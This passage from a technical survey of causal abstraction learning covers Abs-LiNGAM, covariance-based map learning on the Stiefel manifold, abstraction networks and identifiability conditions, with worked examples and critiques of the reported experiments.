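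An earlier method for the same models used an iterative search that could get stuck at a poor solution. DirectLiNGAM needs no starting guess and finishes in as many steps as there are variables. It also accepts prior knowledge about the graph, which Abs-LiNGAM supplies in step 5. Shimizu and colleagues do not assume that paths never cancel, so Abs-LiNGAM needs that assumption only for its constraints.

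The noise in each high-level variable is a weighted sum of the noise in its block. In the four-variable example, the noise of Y₁ is 2E₁ + E₂. A weighted sum of independent non-Gaussian variables is never exactly Gaussian, so DirectLiNGAM can in principle find the high-level graph too. But a sum of many similar terms is close to Gaussian, so finding arrows between large blocks probably takes more data. Purely Gaussian data requires a different method. For example, *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues, 2025) learns linear maps from unpaired samples.

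### Accuracy and run time in simulations

Massidda and colleagues tested Abs-LiNGAM on random models with exponential noise. In the smallest setting, the high-level graph had 5 variables and 8 arrows, and the low-level model had 25 to 50 variables. They compared the low-level graph learned by Abs-LiNGAM with the one plain DirectLiNGAM learned from the low-level data alone, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

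With too few paired samples, Abs-LiNGAM ruled out paths that existed and did worse than the plain method. It matched the plain method once the number of pairs approached the number of low-level variables, as expected from the number of equations.

The next table gives results with 15,000 low-level samples and more than enough pairs. Accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the method ranks a true arrow above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The Abs-LiNGAM figures are for a variant that repeats the high-level search on five random subsets of the data and combines the results.

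| Low-level variables | High-level variables | Pairs | Accuracy, Abs-LiNGAM | Accuracy, DirectLiNGAM | Seconds, Abs-LiNGAM | Seconds, DirectLiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–50 | 5 | 150 | 0.977 ± 0.012 | 0.977 ± 0.011 | 45 ± 13 | 61 ± 12 |
| 50–100 | 10 | 270 | 0.968 ± 0.027 | 0.968 ± 0.025 | 189 ± 51 | 394 ± 94 |
| 100–150 | 10 | 270 | 0.926 ± 0.067 | 0.928 ± 0.061 | 755 ± 140 | 1608 ± 212 |

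Accuracy is practically the same, but the constraints make the method faster. Massidda's talk reports a twofold speed-up for models with 25 to 50 variables, but the paper's figures show a speed-up of about 1.4 at that size and twofold for the larger models. Both methods take about four times as long in the largest setting as in the middle one, so the constraints halve the running time but don't slow its growth with model size.

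Without the repeated subsets, accuracy in the smallest setting was 0.965 ± 0.066. The much larger spread suggests that a few runs found a wrong high-level graph and then ruled out true arrows. Repeating the subsets made no difference in the largest setting.

Massidda and colleagues also ran a version that received the true map and the true high-level model. In the smallest setting, it had an accuracy of 0.977 and took 45 seconds, the same as the learned version. Perfect knowledge of the abstraction, used this way, doesn't make the low-level graph more accurate. An acyclic graph on 5 variables leaves at least 10 of the 20 ordered pairs without a path, and one with 8 arrows leaves at most 12. So the constraints contain little beyond the order of the groups, which DirectLiNGAM can already find from 15,000 samples.

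The method produces a map and a high-level model, which plain DirectLiNGAM does not. That is a stronger reason to use it than the 16 seconds it saves, which would hardly justify collecting 150 paired observations.

The simulated systems also suit the method. They all have exact abstractions, the pairs have no measurement error, and the low-level graphs are dense. The generator links every pair of variables inside a block and draws arrows from each relevant variable to almost every variable in the next linked block. Sparser systems would lack many arrows whose absence can't be inferred from the high-level graph, so the constraints might save less time.

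### Noisy pairs and nonlinear models

Real high-level measurements usually contain error. In an appendix, Massidda and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the high-level half of each pair, so the regression no longer returns exact zeros and a low-level variable can seem relevant to several high-level ones. Since the theory allows each low-level variable to belong to only one group, they keep the largest entry in each row of T, if it exceeds a threshold, and set the rest to zero. They found that repeating the regression for each high-level variable, using only its own group, then helped. These tests used 150 pairs and again 25 to 50 low-level variables. With noise, having as many pairs as unknowns is no longer enough, and more pairs generally give a better estimate.

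Massidda and colleagues leave nonlinear models and hidden common causes to future work. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* requires neither linearity nor paired samples. It assumes that low-level variables influence one another only through a smaller number of hidden factors. For example, a gene might help determine a factor, which then influences other genes. Each factor is a function of its low-level causes, with no noise of its own, and the functions can be nonlinear. The paper proves that the factors form an abstraction of the low-level model. For any distribution of the low-level noise, there is a high-level noise distribution that makes the transformation exact.

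A low-level variable may belong to several factors here, unlike in a linear abstraction that must allow every high-level intervention. To identify the factors, the paper assumes that each has "anchors", low-level variables that influence only that factor or respond only to it. The anchors need not be known in advance. Even with this assumption, the data determine the factors only up to relabeling and rescaling. In Abs-LiNGAM, the paired samples fix the labels and scale because they include measurements of the high-level variables.

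## Gaussian models: recovering the map from covariances alone

Abs-LiNGAM needs paired samples to find the map and non-Gaussian noise to find the two models. The method of D'Acunto and colleagues needs neither. It learns only the map, without a graph, equations or interventional data at either level, but it requires prior knowledge of at least part of the variable map. Neuroscientists often have this knowledge, since the position of a brain region shows which lobe it belongs to.

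The general formulation covers any distributions, but the algorithms assume a linear map and zero-mean Gaussian data. A covariance matrix describes such data completely, so the input is just two matrices, Σ_low and Σ_high. The unknown is a matrix V with a row for each low-level variable and a column for each high-level one, like the matrix T that Massidda and colleagues estimate. If x has covariance Σ_low, then Vᵀx has covariance VᵀΣ_low V, so the equation to solve is

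VᵀΣ_low V = Σ_high

This equation compares only observational distributions, so a map can satisfy it exactly without being interventionally consistent. Total cholesterol, for example, has exactly the variance the formula predicts from LDL and HDL, but is still a bad abstraction. D'Acunto and colleagues assume that the data come from a consistent, constructive abstraction. Even then, the learned map is guaranteed to be consistent only if it is that same abstraction.

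### The semantic embedding principle

The search needs some restriction on V, and D'Acunto and colleagues derive theirs from the semantic embedding principle. It requires the abstraction map τ to have a right inverse, a map β from high-level to low-level states such that τ(β(y)) = y, so embedding the high-level distribution in the low-level space with β and then abstracting it with τ returns the original distribution. Abstracting a low-level distribution and then embedding the result can lose information.

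For a linear map τ(x) = Vᵀx, a right inverse is any matrix U with VᵀU = I. D'Acunto and colleagues choose U = V, so the condition becomes

VᵀV = I

Matrices V that satisfy VᵀV = I have orthonormal columns, meaning that each column has length 1 and any two columns are at right angles. The set of all such matrices of a given size is the Stiefel manifold, a curved surface in the space of matrices. For example, if V is the single column (0.6, 0.8), the high-level value 5 embeds as (3, 4), and abstracting gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 again. The low-level state (5, 0) abstracts to 3, which embeds as (1.8, 2.4), so embedding does not recover the original state.

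D'Acunto and colleagues call this choice convenient because the embedding then preserves the geometry of the high-level space, and a transpose is easier to handle numerically than a general inverse. But the choice excludes much more than the principle does. In a constructive linear map, no two columns of V have a non-zero entry in the same row, so the columns are already orthogonal and a right inverse always exists. The principle alone therefore excludes none of these maps. Requiring orthonormal columns also forces the squared weights in each group to sum to 1.

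This rules out ordinary sums and averages. If n variables count equally, each must have weight 1/√n, whereas the weights are 1 in a sum and 1/n in an average. This difference matters because using the wrong units can produce a wrong map. The table shows an example with two independent low-level variables, with variances 1 and 4, and one high-level variable that depends on both. It ignores the signs of the weights.

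| High-level variable | True weights | Variance | Unit-length weights that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1, 1 | 5 | none |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.96, 0.29 |
| Sum divided by √2 | 0.71, 0.71 | 2.5 | 0.71, 0.71 |

A unit-length map can only produce variances between 1 and 4, so no such map fits the sum. The average is worse, because a map fits it perfectly but gives the first variable more than three times the weight of the second. Multiplying the average by √2 beforehand would fix this, but choosing that factor requires already knowing that the weights are equal.

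The definition also requires every low-level variable to belong to a high-level one, so it excludes a linear version of the two-labs map, which drops tar. Massidda and colleagues' definition allows such a map.

### The objective and its minimum

D'Acunto and colleagues measure misfit with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Its usual drawback, infinite values under interventions, does not arise here because there are no interventions and both covariance matrices are invertible. Write S for VᵀΣ_low V, the covariance that the map produces, and h for the number of high-level variables. For zero-mean Gaussians,

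KL = ½ [ Tr(S⁻¹ Σ_high) + log det S − log det Σ_high − h ]

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and det is its determinant. Only the first two terms depend on V, so the algorithms minimise their sum.

To find the minimum, let r₁, …, r_h be the eigenvalues of S⁻¹ Σ_high, which are all positive. The formula then becomes

KL = ½ Σ (r_k − 1 − log r_k)

Each term is zero at r_k = 1 and positive everywhere else. The divergence is therefore zero exactly when every eigenvalue is 1, which happens only if S = Σ_high.

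In the last row of the table, the high-level variance is 2.5. Putting all the weight on the first variable gives a variance of 1 and a divergence of 0.29. The weights (0.6, 0.8) give a variance of 2.92 and a divergence of 0.006, and equal weights give a divergence of zero.

The function is smooth, but neither it nor the Stiefel manifold is convex. For instance, V and −V fit equally well, and the point halfway between them is the zero matrix, which isn't on the manifold. Every algorithm below therefore needs several random starts.

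### Penalising or forbidding the wrong groups

The prior knowledge is given as a matrix B of 0s and 1s with the same shape as V. A 1 means that the row's low-level variable may belong to the column's high-level variable. A row has a single 1 if its variable's group is known, and several if it is uncertain.

The first version of the problem adds a penalty, λ times the sum of |V_ij| over all the entries that B forbids, and searches over matrices with orthonormal columns. A penalty on absolute values can push entries all the way to zero, but it has a kink there, so D'Acunto and colleagues adapt two methods designed for such functions. (LinSEPAL stands for "linear semantic embedding principle abstraction learner".)

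LinSEPAL-ADMM keeps a separate copy of V's forbidden entries and makes three updates per round. First it moves V along the manifold to reduce the divergence and bring the forbidden entries closer to the copy. Then it shrinks every entry of the copy towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. Finally it adds the remaining difference between the forbidden entries and the copy to a running total, which pulls them together in the next round. D'Acunto and colleagues know of no proof that this scheme converges on a manifold.

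LinSEPAL-PG works without a copy. In each round, it approximates the divergence near the current V with a simple function and finds the direction along the manifold that best reduces this function plus the penalty. It takes a step in that direction, moves the result back onto the manifold, and shortens the step if the divergence has not fallen enough. It is proven to converge, but only to a point where no small change helps, which may not be the best map.

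Neither algorithm guarantees a constructive map. If nobody knows which group a variable belongs to, its row in B allows every group, so the penalty does not prevent V from splitting the variable between groups.

The second version turns the grouping into a constraint. Its algorithm, CLinSEPAL (the C is for "constructive"), writes the map as the entry-by-entry product of B, S and V. Here S is a learned matrix of numbers between 0 and 1 that chooses among the groups B allows. (It has nothing to do with the covariance S above.) Each round goes as follows:

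1. Update the weights V. The algorithm replaces the divergence with a convex function that has the same slope at the current point, minimises it, takes part of the step, and repeats.
2. Update S in the same way, making sure that every high-level variable keeps at least one low-level variable.
3. Move two copies of the whole product to the nearest matrix with orthonormal columns.
4. Round a copy of the grouping, so that each low-level variable belongs only to the high-level variable whose entry is closest to 1.
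5. Add the remaining differences between the originals and their copies to running totals.

Once the copies match the originals, each low-level variable belongs to exactly one group and the map is constructive. The guarantee therefore applies to runs that converge, which D'Acunto and colleagues check numerically. If B is complete, the algorithm skips S and learns only the weights.

### Tests on simulated maps

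The tests with a fully known variable map had 12 low-level variables and 2, 4 or 6 high-level ones. D'Acunto and colleagues did not test more than 6 high-level variables because some groups would then contain a single variable, whose weight can only be 1 or −1. They generated 30 true maps for each size, ran every algorithm from 50 random starts, and kept the run with the lowest divergence.

All three algorithms reached a low divergence and recovered the correct groups, which B already specified. With 4 high-level variables, CLinSEPAL and LinSEPAL-ADMM learned weights closer to the true ones than LinSEPAL-PG did, which stops as soon as the divergence falls below 0.0001. With 2 high-level variables, the weights from all three were far from the true ones despite the good fit, because many different matrices then solve the equation. The weights improved as the number of high-level variables grew.

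Even the good results are weaker than they look, because the distance measure compares the absolute values of the maps' entries. V and −V fit equally well, so D'Acunto and colleagues had to treat them as equivalent, but they did this by ignoring the sign of each entry separately. If the true map were LDL plus HDL, suitably scaled, then LDL minus HDL would count as a perfect answer. Taking the smaller of the distances to V and −V would have treated the two as equivalent without hiding such errors.

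The tests with partial knowledge were much smaller, with 4 low-level and 2 high-level variables. D'Acunto and colleagues withheld the group assignments of one, two or three of the low-level variables and used 30 true maps with 30 starts each. They treated an algorithm as unreliable if fewer than 90% of its maps were constructive. With one assignment withheld, all three algorithms did about as well as with full knowledge. With two withheld, LinSEPAL-PG fell below 90%, and LinSEPAL-ADMM produced fewer constructive maps than CLinSEPAL. With three withheld, only CLinSEPAL still worked, and its weights were slightly further from the true ones.

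This is good evidence for using the constraint instead of the penalty. It is little evidence of whether CLinSEPAL can search a large space of groupings, since even with three variables withheld there are at most seven possible groupings, few enough to run the fully informed version on each.

### The brain-imaging study

D'Acunto and colleagues also applied CLinSEPAL to brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, which recorded the resting brain activity of healthy adults. They estimated the covariance matrix from one person's recordings of 45 regions (44 in the left hemisphere, plus the vermis, which lies between the hemispheres). They then imagined a second team that had studied the same brain at a coarser resolution.

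In the first scenario, the second team divides the brain into 14 larger regions. Anatomy determines which large region contains each small one, so B is complete, and CLinSEPAL recovered the true map. In the second scenario, the team groups the regions into 8 functional networks, such as the motor and visual networks. Studies differ on which regions serve which function, so some rows of B have several 1s. CLinSEPAL found the correct groups and came very close to the true weights when there was little uncertainty, but it assigned some regions to the wrong network when there was more.

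D'Acunto and colleagues generated the second team's data from the low-level data, using a map they chose with orthonormal columns, so an exact map of the right form was guaranteed to exist. The study shows that CLinSEPAL can handle 45 variables with a realistic covariance matrix, which the synthetic tests did not show. But real coarse recordings might not be related to fine ones by any such map. If the second team averaged the activity in each large region, the weight vectors would not have unit length, and the algorithm could find the wrong map or none. The study also involved no brain interventions, so it could not test whether the map is interventionally consistent.

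### Networks of many models

Neuroscientists use many brain atlases, so there may be more than two models to relate. D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025), in *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, define a causal abstraction network, in which each node is a model and each link is an abstraction map from a finer model to a coarser one. One of their examples has a detailed model with variables X₁, X₂ and X₃ and two coarser models:

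- Y₁ = X₂ and Y₂ = 0.83 X₁ + 0.56 X₃
- Z₁ = X₁ and Z₂ = 0.29 X₂ + 0.96 X₃

Each coarse model is linked to the detailed model but not to the other coarse models. The paper calls a network consistent if mapping a coarse model's distribution down to the detailed model and back up along any link returns the original distribution. This condition is the semantic embedding principle, and it differs from interventional consistency.

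Abstractions can be chained, because the product of two matrices with orthonormal columns also has orthonormal columns. *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* uses this to solve fewer learning problems. Each pair of models is a separate problem, so ten models give 45. The search sorts the models by size, rules out pairs with a quick test on the eigenvalues of their covariances, and starts with neighboring models in the order. If it finds a map from model 1 to model 2 and another from model 2 to model 3, it can skip the pair of models 1 and 3. The procedure assumes a complete B for every pair.

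For each remaining pair, an algorithm called SPECTRAL looks directly for a V that solves VᵀΣ_low V = Σ_high, without minimising a divergence. Let A be a matrix with AAᵀ = Σ_low, and let C be a matrix with CᵀΣ_high C = I. Multiplying the equation by Cᵀ on the left and C on the right turns it into

TᵀT = I, where T = AᵀVC

The problem is now to find two matrices with orthonormal columns, V and T (unrelated to the earlier map T), that satisfy T = AᵀVC. In each round, SPECTRAL updates the allowed entries of V by solving a set of linear equations, moves T and a copy of V to the nearest matrices with orthonormal columns, and updates running totals of the mismatches, as CLinSEPAL does. Every update has an explicit formula, so a round takes time proportional to the cube of the number of low-level variables. The earlier algorithms take about that long for each of many inner steps. The set of allowed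 matrices is still not convex, so SPECTRAL also needs random restarts.

On the earlier tests with 12 low-level variables, SPECTRAL performed about as well as the other three algorithms. *Networks of Causal Abstractions* recommends it for Gaussian data because it needs less computation. It can also handle non-invertible covariance matrices, as the network tests required.

Those tests used ten models with 2 to 20 variables each, linked in a chain, a star or a tree, with 30 simulated datasets for each shape. SPECTRAL never reported a link that did not exist, and with up to 100 restarts per pair it found nearly all the real ones. Only the star and the tree could reveal false links, because in the chain every model is an abstraction of all the finer ones, so all 45 pairs are real links.

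The simulated data also made the maps unusually easy to find. The simulation started from the coarsest model and embedded its distribution in all the finer ones, so the finer models had no variation of their own. The networks papers call such a set of matching distributions a global section. In the three-variable example, this means X₁, X₂ and X₃ must keep the fixed ratio 1.42 : 0.29 : 0.96. In the ten-model tests, each low-level variable was simply its weight times the high-level variable it belonged to. Someone who knew the groups could have found the size of each weight by dividing the low-level variable's standard deviation by the high-level variable's. Real detailed models have variation that the coarse ones leave out, and neither paper tests whether the search can recover a network of such models.

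### Mixtures and an example from finance

*Networks of Causal Abstractions* extends the approach to mixtures of Gaussians, which can describe a system that switches between several states. Its algorithm, MIXTURE-CALSEP, has to learn both V and which low-level component corresponds to which high-level one. It alternates between matching the components with the Sinkhorn algorithm and adjusting V by gradient descent, with a Wasserstein distance as the loss.

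Mixtures can make the map easier to learn. When the matching of components was known, the learned weights were closer to the truth than in the single-Gaussian tests. D'Acunto and colleagues suggest this is because one map, V, has to fit several covariance matrices at once.

They also tried MIXTURE-CALSEP without any information about the variable map, on one model with six variables and two coarse versions of it. They tested all 62 ways of splitting the six variables into two labelled groups. The first coarse version was a true constructive abstraction, and its loss fell below 0.0001 with the correct grouping. No other grouping fitted as reliably. In the second version, each high-level variable combined all six low-level ones, and no grouping brought the loss below 0.1. In this case, the loss showed which grouping was correct and whether a constructive map existed.

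D'Acunto and colleagues applied their method to a simulated trading system with five agents that invest in US industry portfolios. They fitted the coarsest agent's model to market returns from 2020, 2022 and 2023, and generated the other four agents' models by embedding it. The portfolios are equally weighted averages of stocks, but the maps use weights of 1/√n instead of 1/n because their columns must be orthonormal. The algorithm recovered all the links and matched the components correctly, with small errors in the weights.

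Those small errors visibly changed the agents' investments. With the true map, one agent divided 35% of its money equally among three portfolios and 65% equally among three others. With the learned map, it put nearly the same shares into just one portfolio from each group. D'Acunto and colleagues consider the difference largely superficial, and inside the simulation it is, because the portfolios in a group are exact copies of one another. Spreading money among them does not reduce risk, and tiny differences in the weights determine which one looks safest. Real portfolios in the same group aren't perfectly correlated, so an investor who followed the learned map would lose the benefit of holding all three.

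## When data determine the map, and what data are needed

A map with zero loss fits the data, but other maps may fit just as well. A map is identifiable from given data and assumptions if it is the only map that satisfies the assumptions and would still fit with unlimited samples. A weaker definition allows harmless ambiguities, such as the order in which one lists the high-level variables.

Causal inference usually applies the term "identifiable" to questions about effects. Many SCMs typically fit the available data, as Felekis and colleagues explain in their work on transferring effects between populations, and the answer to a causal question is identifiable only if all those models agree on it. Xia and Bareinboim study this for abstractions whose map is already known, whereas here the map is unknown. They show that, with a known map, a high-level effect is identifiable exactly when it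 would be identifiable by ordinary means in the high-level model.

### An example in which observation is not enough

Suppose the detailed model has two variables, and the first causes the second:

X₁ = E₁

X₂ = 0.6 X₁ + E₂

The noise terms are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variances 1 and 0.64. Both variables then have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The coarse model has the same equations for Y₁ and Y₂, and the correct map is the identity. But the swap, Y₁ = X₂ and Y₂ = X₁, gives the same observational distribution, because swapping the variables does not change the covariance matrix. Observational data therefore cannot distinguish the two maps, however large the sample.

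A single intervention can distinguish the identity from the swap. Under do(X₁ = 2), X₂ has mean 1.2 and variance 0.64. The identity translates this intervention into do(Y₁ = 2), and the coarse model correctly predicts the same mean and variance for Y₂. The swap translates it into do(Y₂ = 2). Setting an effect doesn't change its cause, so the coarse model predicts that Y₁ keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1. But applying the swap to X₁ and X₂ gives Y₁ a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.64, so the swap fails.

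Knowing the variable map or the direction of the arrow in the graph would also rule out the swap. So would assuming non-Gaussian noise, because the two orders would then give different observational distributions. Without interventional data, some such assumption is necessary. *Neural Causal Abstractions* proves that observational distributions almost never determine interventional ones, and that this also holds for the high-level model.

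Interventions do not always determine the map either. The map Y₁ = −X₁, Y₂ = −X₂ also fits the observations. It translates do(X₁ = 2) into do(Y₁ = −2), for which the coarse model predicts that Y₂ has mean −1.2 and variance 0.64. The map produces the same distribution. It also agrees with the coarse model under every other intervention, because a linear model with symmetric, zero-mean noise stays the same when every variable changes sign. Knowing ω, which translates do(X₁ = 2) into do(Y₁ = 2), is enough to exclude this map, and so is having one paired sample.

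Discrete models can have the same problem. Suppose that in both labs' models half the population smokes, and the probability of cancer is 0.3 without smoking and 0.7 with it. A map that swaps the two codes for smoking and also the two codes for cancer then matches every observational and interventional distribution. The interventions recovered the lost key in the original example only because its probabilities, 0.2 and 0.5, lack this symmetry.

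### Counting equations for the covariance method

In their covariance method, D'Acunto and colleagues look for a matrix V such that VᵀΣ_low V = Σ_high, and they point out that the solution is not unique. Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of equations gives a rough idea of how many solutions there are.

Let ℓ be the number of low-level variables and h the number of high-level ones. If the variable map is known, each low-level variable has one weight, so there are ℓ unknowns. Each column of V must have length 1, which leaves ℓ − h free. Both sides of the equation are symmetric h × h matrices, so it amounts to h(h + 1)/2 separate equations. The simulations with a known variable map all had ℓ = 12:

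| h | Free weights | Equations | Expected solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3 | a 7-dimensional family |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | isolated points |
| 6 | 6 | 21 | isolated points |

In a smaller example of such a family, three independent low-level variables have variances 1, 2 and 3, and one high-level variable has variance 2. There are two free weights and one equation, so the solutions form a curve. It includes the weights (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), (0.71, 0, 0.71) and (0, 1, 0). The first map weights the three variables equally and the last ignores two of them, but all three maps give a variance of 2.

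The count agrees with the experiments, where the learned weights were far from the true ones at h = 2. Free weights outnumber equations when ℓ > h(h + 3)/2, which for h = 2 means more than 5 low-level variables.

In the brain-imaging study, mapping 45 regions to 14 larger ones gives 105 equations for 31 free weights. Mapping them to 8 functional networks gives 36 equations for 37 free weights, so we would expect a curve of exact solutions even if the grouping were certain. The algorithm still came very close to the true weights when there was little uncertainty about the groups. The curve may be short, but having fewer equations than weights is a reason not to rely on that result for other brains or other groupings.

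The totals can also mislead when groups are very unequal. A group of n low-level variables has n − 1 free weights but appears in only h of the equations, so some of its weights stay undetermined if n is greater than h + 1. With h = 4, this happens when a group contains at least six of the twelve variables. Some covariance matrices contain no information about the weights. For example, if the low-level variables are independent and have equal variances, every unit-length map with the right groups produces the same high-level covariance.

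Even when the solutions are isolated points, there is more than one, because V and −V always both fit. If the high-level variables fall into k sets with no correlation between sets, the columns of V for each set can change sign separately, which gives 2ᵏ equally good maps.

Most of the information about V comes from the variable map. Without it, an orthonormal V has many more free entries, and by parameter count the solutions form a family of dimension h(ℓ − h − 1). For ℓ = 12, this dimension is 18, 28 and 30 for h = 2, 4 and 6, so adding high-level variables no longer helps.

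Additional covariance matrices help if the same map has to fit all of them. With h = 2, each new pair of matrices can add three equations, so four pairs could in principle fix the ten free weights. This supports D'Acunto and colleagues' explanation of why mixtures of Gaussians led to more accurate weights. Experiments that change the low-level covariance without changing the map would help in the same way.

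### When no map can fit

One can also test whether any solution exists by comparing eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances along its principal directions, and a unit-length combination of variables cannot have a variance below the smallest eigenvalue or above the largest. Every eigenvalue of Σ_high must therefore lie within the range of the eigenvalues of Σ_low, as D'Acunto and colleagues note.

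*Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* uses a stronger condition, known as interlacing. Sort the low-level eigenvalues as λ₁ ≤ … ≤ λ_ℓ and the high-level ones as κ₁ ≤ … ≤ κ_h. A map can exist only if

λ_i ≤ κ_i ≤ λ_{i+ℓ−h} for every i from 1 to h

Suppose the low-level eigenvalues are 1, 2, 3 and 10 and the high-level ones are 4 and 6. The range condition holds because 4 and 6 both lie between 1 and 10. Interlacing fails because κ₁ is 4 but can be at most λ₃ = 3. This limit holds because any two-dimensional set of combinations includes one orthogonal to the low-level direction with variance 10, and the variance of that combination is at most 3.

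Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since neither depends on how the low-level variables are grouped. For example, suppose the four low-level variables are independent, with variances 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the two high-level variables have variance 3.5 each and covariance 1.5. The high-level eigenvalues are 2 and 5, so interlacing holds. But a constructive map builds the two high-level variables from separate groups of low-level variables. Since the low-level variables are independent, the high-level variables would be uncorrelated, so no constructive map exists.

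The test also doesn't help with data like those in the ten-model simulations, where the interlacing condition held for all 45 pairs of models, even in the star, which has only nine real links. And a failed test may only mean that the units are wrong. For example, the plain sum in the earlier table has a variance of 5, outside the range from 1 to 4, although a valid linear abstraction produces it.

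### What each method needs in advance

The methods described so far resolve these ambiguities with different kinds of prior knowledge:

| Method | Both models | Both graphs | ω | Interventional data | Paired samples | Variable map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zennaro and colleagues | yes | yes | no | computed from the models | no | yes |
| COTA | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Massidda and colleagues | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
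| D'Acunto and colleagues | no | no | no | no | no | at least part |
| *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* | no | no | no | optional | no | no |

A method with many noes in its row may still assume a lot. The methods of Massidda and colleagues, D'Acunto and colleagues, and the networks paper require linear maps, and the last two also require weights of unit length. Felekis and colleagues' robust method from 2025 assumes additive noise, no hidden common causes, and faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data appears in the graph. The last method in the table needs no data from the coarse level, but it requires the number of high-level variables as input.

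Only two of the rows come with an argument that the data determine the map. In Abs-LiNGAM, the regression has a single solution given enough exact pairs. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* has a uniqueness theorem, described below. The question is open for the covariance method. D'Acunto and colleagues hope that existing identifiability results for SCMs will carry over to abstractions, which might sometimes make interventional data unnecessary. They are more cautious in their later networks paper, where they say the method guarantees only that the map's structure is right, and only because the user supplies that structure. They add that a stronger guarantee might require interventional and even counterfactual data.

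Identifying a map does not show that it is consistent, as total cholesterol illustrates. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives a related counterexample for models with hidden variables. In it, the assumptions of an identifiability theorem hold, and the data determine the model up to the order and scale of its variables. But the model still gives wrong results when one treats the experimenters' actions as interventions on its variables.

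### Interventions that determine the level of detail

If the data cannot identify a detailed model, they may still identify a coarser one. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, work out which one. In their setting nobody observes the causal variables directly. Researchers see only measurements, such as images, that are a smooth and invertible function of the hidden variables. The data consist of measurements before and after an intervention on an unknown set of targets, with the noise unchanged for everything the intervention does not affect. (These pairs are both at the same level, unlike the paired samples in the table.)

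Earlier work showed that such data identify the whole model if there are interventions on every hidden variable individually. Li and colleagues allow any collection of target sets. The groups of variables that the data can separate follow from three steps:

1. For each target set, list the variables that stay the same, which are those neither in the set nor downstream of it.
2. Put two variables in the same group if every list contains both of them or neither.
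3. Draw an arrow from one group to another if any variable in the first directly causes a variable in the second.

In their example with five variables, variable 5 influences variable 3, which influences variable 4. The experiments target the sets {3}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}. Experiments on the first two sets leave variables 1, 2 and 5 unchanged, and experiments on the third leave only 1 and 2 unchanged. The groups are therefore {1, 2}, {5} and {3, 4}. No experiment targets variable 5 alone, but the data still separate it from the rest, because only variable 5 changes in the third kind of experiment and not in the others.

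A second theorem in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* shows that variable 3 can also be recovered if it takes real values, because it is the only variable in both {3} and {3, 4}. It does not show how variables 3 and 4 are causally related. Both results assume faithfulness, differentiable mechanisms and noise with a continuous distribution.

The theorems help in planning experiments, because one can compute the groups for a proposed set of interventions before running any of them. But they don't solve the problem of learning τ, because each group keeps all the information in its variables, with no value map that sums or averages them. Li and colleagues also don't claim to have a practical learning method, and give only a toy example.

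The theorems leave the coordinates inside each group undetermined, so two researchers could recover the same group {3, 4} but encode its values differently. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that one can re-encode the values inside each group with any invertible function and reorder the coordinates without breaking any constructive abstraction built on those groups. One only has to keep track of which group each coordinate belongs to. Any other invertible change of encoding breaks at least one of these abstractions.

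Mixing groups can turn an intervention that sets a variable to a constant into one that makes it depend on another variable. Suppose there are two bits, each its own group, and we replace the first with a bit that is 1 when the original two differ. Setting the original first bit to 0 now makes the new bit a copy of the second.

Zaghw and colleagues assume deterministic models, with the groups and an exact abstraction already given. They list recovering the groups, τ and ω under explicit assumptions as one of the main open problems. They also tested how well interventions transfer between separately trained autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct data. Of ten networks meant to receive interventions from a reference network, only four reconstructed the data accurately enough to use. In those four, the transferred interventions had errors of 0.009 to 0.012 on a normalised scale,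 compared with 0.007 in the reference network. Fitting the translation between networks required paired encodings of the same observations.

### Learning the coarse model from low-level data alone

In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, by Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, the high-level variables are the hidden factors through which the low-level variables influence one another. The paper calls a low-level graph low-rank if it has few such factors.

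A graph with six low-level variables and two factors shows how the data can reveal the factors. X₁ and X₂ influence the first factor, which influences X₄ and X₅. X₂ and X₃ influence the second factor, which influences X₅ and X₆. Someone who sees only the low-level variables finds these effects:

| Cause | Effects |
|---|---|
| X₁ | X₄, X₅ |
| X₂ | X₄, X₅, X₆ |
| X₃ | X₅, X₆ |

X₁ and X₃ are anchors because each influences only one factor. Their sets of effects are minimal, meaning that no other variable in the table has a set of effects strictly contained in either one. The effects of X₂ are the union of these two sets. X₄ and X₆ are anchors on the other side because each responds to only one factor. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* proves that if every factor has an anchor on each side, the minimal sets always belong to anchors, and the low-level graph determines the factors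 up to their order.

The low-level graph must itself be identifiable. The paper uses a theorem by Lopez and colleagues (2022) for this, which requires faithfulness, no hidden common causes, and at least two low-level causes for every factor. The X₁ → X₂ example above violates the last condition because its only effect has a single cause.

The values of the factors are harder to determine than the graph. Any invertible transformation of a factor leaves the low-level model unchanged if the mechanisms that use the factor reverse the transformation. If each factor is a linear function of its causes, its values are determined up to a change of scale and origin. The map ω is also unusual here because setting X₂ replaces its contribution to both factors with a constant, without setting either factor. This lets a variable belong to two factors without breaking consistency.

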